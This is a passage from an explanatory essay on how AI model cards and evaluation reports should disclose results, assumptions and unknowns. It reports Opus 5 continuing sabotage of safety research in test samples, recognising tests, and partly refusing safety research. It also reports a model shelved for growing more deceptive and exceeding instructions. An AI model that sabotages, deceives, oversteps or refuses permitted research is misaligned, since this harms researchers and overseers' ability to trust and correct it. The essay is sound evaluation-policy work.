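| STREAM | How it built, ran and graded each test, and what would change its conclusion | The report does not meet an item on the checklist |
| EvalCards | A benchmark, metric, prompting method and score for each ability, plus outside risk assessments | A field is empty |
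| Evaluation Cards | Nothing beyond what it already publishes | The software displays a warning |
| Safety case | An argument that leads from the evidence to a claim about safety | A step in the argument has no support |
| Audit with graded assurance | Its records, and possibly the model itself | The auditor lists what they did not check |

STREAM is the most detailed of these on reporting a single test. Its checklist includes the exact model version, the active safeguards, the number of runs and the uncertainty of the result. It also covers what findings would show the developer's conclusion to be wrong, whether the developer fixed these conditions in advance, and any notable disagreement about what the results meant. McCaslin and colleagues point out that the checklist covers the quality of reporting, not the quality of the tests, so a developer could meet every item with a bad test.

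*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies the STREAM checklist, which all three researchers helped to write, to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of the 28 items are alternatives, which left 23 to compare. Of these, 16 were met fully or in part by at least one report, but no report met more than 11 for any one test, and Gemini's never met more than 5. None of the reports gave an example question, a full account of elicitation, or specific conditions that would falsify the conclusion. All three came out before the checklist, so these results describe reporting in spring 2025, before STREAM, and not how many developers have adopted it since.

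An example from Reed and colleagues shows why such details matter. OpenAI tested o3 and its predecessor o1 on questions about faults in virology experiments, with one correct answer to each question. Both scored 59%. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran it in the form it recommends, where a model has to find all the correct answers, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. All four figures are sound measurements, but a reader who inferred from the first two that o3 was no better than o1 at virology would have been wrong. OpenAI had stated which form it used, but it couldn't have warned readers that this differed from the recommended form, because SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report.

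Dhar and colleagues filled in EvalCards from public information. Their card for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, has eleven scores for abilities and "N.A." under both safety tests and outside risk assessments. The card for OLMo 2, another small model, has nine scores for abilities, one for safety and no outside assessment. The "N.A." entries are useful because they make the imbalance between ability and safety reporting obvious. But "N.A." could mean that nobody ran a test, that the developer ran one and kept the result private, or that the field doesn't apply. A developer would know which, and could write "not tested" or "not published" instead. Dhar and colleagues also want developers to link each card to a form for challenging its claims, and to publish deadlines for answering.

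The system built by Reuel and colleagues covers 5,816 models and about 102,000 results. In 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both developers and outsiders had reported on, developers gave none of the basic settings, while outsiders gave 16.6% of them. For 98.2% of all pairs, only one party had reported a result, so readers could rarely compare a score with anyone else's. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the system's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases.

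These figures depend on what the software could collect. Much of the data comes from leaderboards and contributors, and some developers may have published the missing settings in documents the collection doesn't include. The finding that the typical benchmark had only 10.7% of its documentation fields filled in has the same limitation, because the system had a matching documentation record for only 211 of its 635 benchmarks. Still, a reader who has to search several documents for a basic setting is not much better off than one who can't find it at all.

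### Safety cases and outside audits

All three reporting formats list results. A safety case also has to connect the results to a conclusion. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes safety cases as a way for developers to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. To argue that Opus 5 will not compromise safety research inside the company, Anthropic would have to show that the model rarely compromised research in tests, that it behaves the same way in real work, and that the tests covered the main ways of doing damage. The UK AI Security Institute's results support the first step, but its caveats leave the other two unsupported. A reader might miss this gap in a list of results, but in a safety case Anthropic would have to support those steps or admit that it can't.

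In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run with reinforcement learning, the part of post-training in which a model practises tasks and a grader rewards its successes. The company calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines advise developers to track whether models recognise tests, to set thresholds that block further progress, and to store transcripts where nobody can alter them, The Indian Express reports in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. They cover training but not deployment, so the librarian would not learn anything from them alone about the product she uses.

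In November, OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and now requires a safety review before a model moves to its next stage, including deployment. Safety cases therefore have the clearest evidence of adoption by a frontier developer of all the proposals in the table. But this evidence is OpenAI's own account of an internal process, and outsiders can judge the arguments in the safety cases only if OpenAI publishes them.

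Outside audits are also becoming more common, though they vary greatly in depth. Financial auditors distinguish levels of assurance by how much they have checked, and AI auditors could do the same. At the lowest level, an auditor only reads what the developer has written. In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, a researcher at Redwood Research assessed a study of accidental training on the chain of thought, discussed it with OpenAI staff and mostly agreed with it. The review cites METR's assessment of Anthropic's sabotage risk report as a model for such work. At the next level, an auditor would compare published claims with internal records, as the Illinois bill requires. At a higher level, an auditor would run independent tests, as the UK AI Security Institute did with Opus 5, and then check that the developer had fixed any problems.

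A recent review of OpenAI shows why a card should state how far each claim has been verified. METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in the company's internal systems, including its monitoring. OpenAI says it has since fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). If OpenAI wrote in a card that "outside experts reviewed our safeguards and we fixed the problems they found", most readers would assume that the experts had checked the fixes. An honest card would present the fixes as OpenAI's own claim.

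### A worked entry

In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, Opus 5 continued sabotage already under way in 2 of 1,482 samples. Anthropic's report of this result is a good example of honest disclosure because it includes the count, the settings and the institute's own doubts. The card rounds the rate to 0.1%, but 2/1,482 is closer to 0.13%.

The exact 95% interval for the true rate *p* comes from the binomial distribution. Its upper end is the rate at which two cases or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time:

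(1 − *p*)¹⁴⁸² + 1,482 × *p*(1 − *p*)¹⁴⁸¹ + 1,097,421 × *p*²(1 − *p*)¹⁴⁸⁰ = 0.025.

The three terms are the probabilities of zero, one and two cases, and 1,097,421 is the number of ways to choose two samples out of 1,482. The solution is about 0.49%. The lower end is the rate at which two cases or more would occur only 2.5% of the time:

1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁴⁸² − 1,482 × *p*(1 − *p*)¹⁴⁸¹ = 0.025.

This gives about 0.016%, so the interval runs from roughly 0.02% to 0.5%, and its upper end is thirty times its lower end. A full entry could look like this:

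| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Result (measured) | Continued compromising safety research in 2 of 1,482 samples: 0.13%, 95% interval 0.02% to 0.5% |
| Version | Pre-release snapshot, without external safety classifiers |
| Settings | Extra-high reasoning effort; temperature 1.0, meaning that the software picks tokens according to the model's own probabilities |
| Test distribution | Simulated research inside an AI company, starting from transcripts with sabotage under way; few scenarios |
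| Could the model recognise the test? | Yes, when asked; it mentioned a possible test unprompted in 2.8% of samples |
| Verdict (inferred) | The released model would continue sabotage less than 0.5% of the time in similar situations |
| Assumptions | Later training made little difference, and the model did not behave better because it recognised the test |
| Not tested | Risks other than sabotage of research |
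| Not testable with present methods | Whether the model acted on a suspicion that it did not write down |
| What would overturn the verdict | 14 or more cases in a repeat with 1,482 samples of the released version; or a rate clearly above 0.5% in new scenarios, or when researchers suppress the model's representation of a test |

The institute doesn't say what would overturn its result, so the conditions in the last row are only examples. The number 14 comes from the same calculation and is the smallest count that would put the whole 95% interval above 0.5%.

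The interval accounts only for sampling error and is calculated as if the 1,482 samples were independent, but many of them probably continue the same few transcripts. If both cases came from one transcript, the rate might be much higher in similar situations and close to zero in all others. The institute does not report how many transcripts there were or how the two cases were distributed among them. A developer following this format should include both.

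For the continuation test, the institute reports only that the models could reliably tell its scenarios from real work when asked, partly because the scenarios involve higher stakes than most real work. Its best-known figure on recognition, Opus 5's 95% accuracy at telling real data from imitations, comes from a separate test in which the model starts the research task afresh, so it does not belong in this entry.

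A model card should also report two other results alongside the sabotage rate. Opus 5's reasoning and its output disagreed in 1.6% of cases, compared with 5.4% for Opus 4.8 and 15.6% for Mythos 5. This makes its written reasoning somewhat better evidence, although the figure doesn't cover reasoning the model never wrote down. Opus 5 also partly refused to help with safety research in 11.1% of cases, slightly more than Opus 4.8 (9.4%) and Mythos 5 (7.2%). The sabotage rate leaves out these partial refusals because they are not sabotage, but they can delay the same research.

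### What a clean audit is worth

Developers often report that auditors looked for a hidden problem and found none. How reassuring this is depends on how likely the problem was beforehand and how often such an audit would find it. Let *p* be the probability, before the audit, that the model has a hidden problem, and *d* the probability that the audit detects a problem that exists. An audit can come out clean because there is no problem, which has the probability 1 − *p*, or because the auditors missed one, which has the probability *p*(1 − *d*). These add up to 1 − *pd*, so after a clean audit the probability of a hidden problem is

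*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*).

If *p* is 10% and the audit detects half of all problems, the remaining probability is 0.05 / 0.95, or about 5.3%. The table shows it for other values. The 13% detection rate is roughly what investigators achieved with a natural language autoencoder in the auditing game on Haiku.

| Probability before the audit | Audit detects 13% | Audit detects 50% | Audit detects 90% |
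|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 8.8% | 5.3% | 1.1% |
| 30% | 27% | 18% | 4.1% |

A clean audit with the 13% method hardly changes a reader's estimate of the probability of a problem. Even after a clean audit with the 90% method, a reader who started at 30% should have a higher estimate than one who started at 1% and never saw an audit. Since readers will disagree about the starting probability, *p*, a developer should publish the method's detection rate, *d*, and let them calculate the updated probability themselves.

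The formula holds only if auditors never report a problem in a sound model. If they raise a false alarm for 20% of sound models, a clean audit is weaker evidence because fewer sound models pass. In the example with 10% and 50%, the remaining probability rises from 5.3% to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.9 × 0.8), or about 6.5%.

It also assumes that the detection rate, *d*, is right for the problem in question. Researchers can measure *d* only on problems they have planted, and natural ones may be easier or harder to find. If a developer has not measured a detection rate for the kind of problem it is worried about, it should report the clean audit without claiming that the risk has fallen by any particular amount.

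A second clean audit with a detection rate of 50% would lower the probability from 5.3% to 2.7%, provided it doesn't tend to miss the same problems as the first.

Finally, the developer must publish the result whatever it is. Suppose a developer repeats an audit until one comes out clean and publishes only that one. If each audit has a 50% chance of detecting a serious problem, the developer would soon get a clean result even for a model that has one. A reader who knew this would have to keep their estimate at 10%. The card should therefore state how many audits the developer commissioned and what each found.

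### Objections to disclosing unknowns

One objection is that candour puts developers at a disadvantage. A developer who lists twenty gaps looks worse than a rival who lists none, even if the rival has tested less. If customers and journalists judge developers by the number of gaps they admit, developers have an incentive to admit fewer.

A common format reduces this problem by making omissions visible. In the system built by Reuel and colleagues, a developer who doesn't disclose how it prompted a model gets a plain warning that the information is missing, so it gains less by withholding it. There is also some evidence that openness can earn praise. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it had become more deceptive and more inclined to exceed its instructions, Zvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, praised the company for being "loud" about it. But he also judged that the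 decision left Anthropic in a strong position, and praise from a commentator on AI safety will not make up for lost customers. He reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to found a joint standards body by early 2027. If it required the same disclosures from all its members, candour would not put any of them at a disadvantage to the others.

Others worry that detail helps people who want to misuse a model, and that published test questions end up in training data and spoil the test. Both worries are justified for some details. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers leave dangerous details out of the public report, show them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that body. Readers then have to trust that body, but they don't have to rely only on the developer's word.

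Reed and colleagues argue that one sample question is enough to give readers a good idea of a test without leaking the rest. For example, Anthropic tested Opus 4 on 33 private questions about biological weapons. Without a sample, readers couldn't tell whether these required recalling simple facts or planning several difficult steps, which would greatly change what a high score means. A developer can also disclose that a safeguard has a weakness, and how serious it is, without explaining how to exploit it.

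Few people read long cards, and adding assumptions and conditions to every result would make them longer. Reuel and colleagues keep the full record but show most readers a summary, which states in plain language what a test measures, its main caveat and whom it is for. Specialists can switch to a view with all the settings. The policy experts they interviewed liked this, and one said it saves a great deal of time. However, the researchers have not yet tested systematically whether the summary helps readers understand results better. If the developer chooses the main caveat, it may pick a harmless one, so an outside tester should have a say.

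Caveats can also turn into boilerplate. After a few years, every card might contain the same paragraph about the limits of testing, and readers would learn to skip it. OpenAI correctly notes that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, but that is equally true of any tested model. The institute's caveats on Opus 5 are better because they concern the specific test it ran. If a caveat would be just as true of last year's model, developers should replace it with something specific, such as a number, an untested use or a result that would change the verdict.

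The hardest objection to answer is that admissions can create legal liability. If a developer writes that it never tested a model on medical questions and a patient is harmed, the patient's lawyer could quote the card to show that the developer knew about the gap. A cautious legal department might prefer to word the admission vaguely or leave it out.

California and New York ban misleading statements about catastrophic risks, which weakens developers' incentive to stay silent about those risks. The bans do not cover invented citations or bad medical advice, so the incentive is stronger there. But a specific statement of limits can also serve as a warning, which may help the developer if a customer ignores it. A hospital that reads "We have not tested this model on questions about drug doses" knows what to check before using the model, whereas a general warning that "the model may make mistakes"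 protects neither the hospital nor its patients.

Legislators could remove more of the legal risk of disclosure by barring plaintiffs from using a model card's stated limits as evidence of negligence. But a blanket rule would also protect a developer who disclosed a serious danger and released the model anyway. A narrower rule could protect the disclosure while leaving the developer liable for its decision to release.
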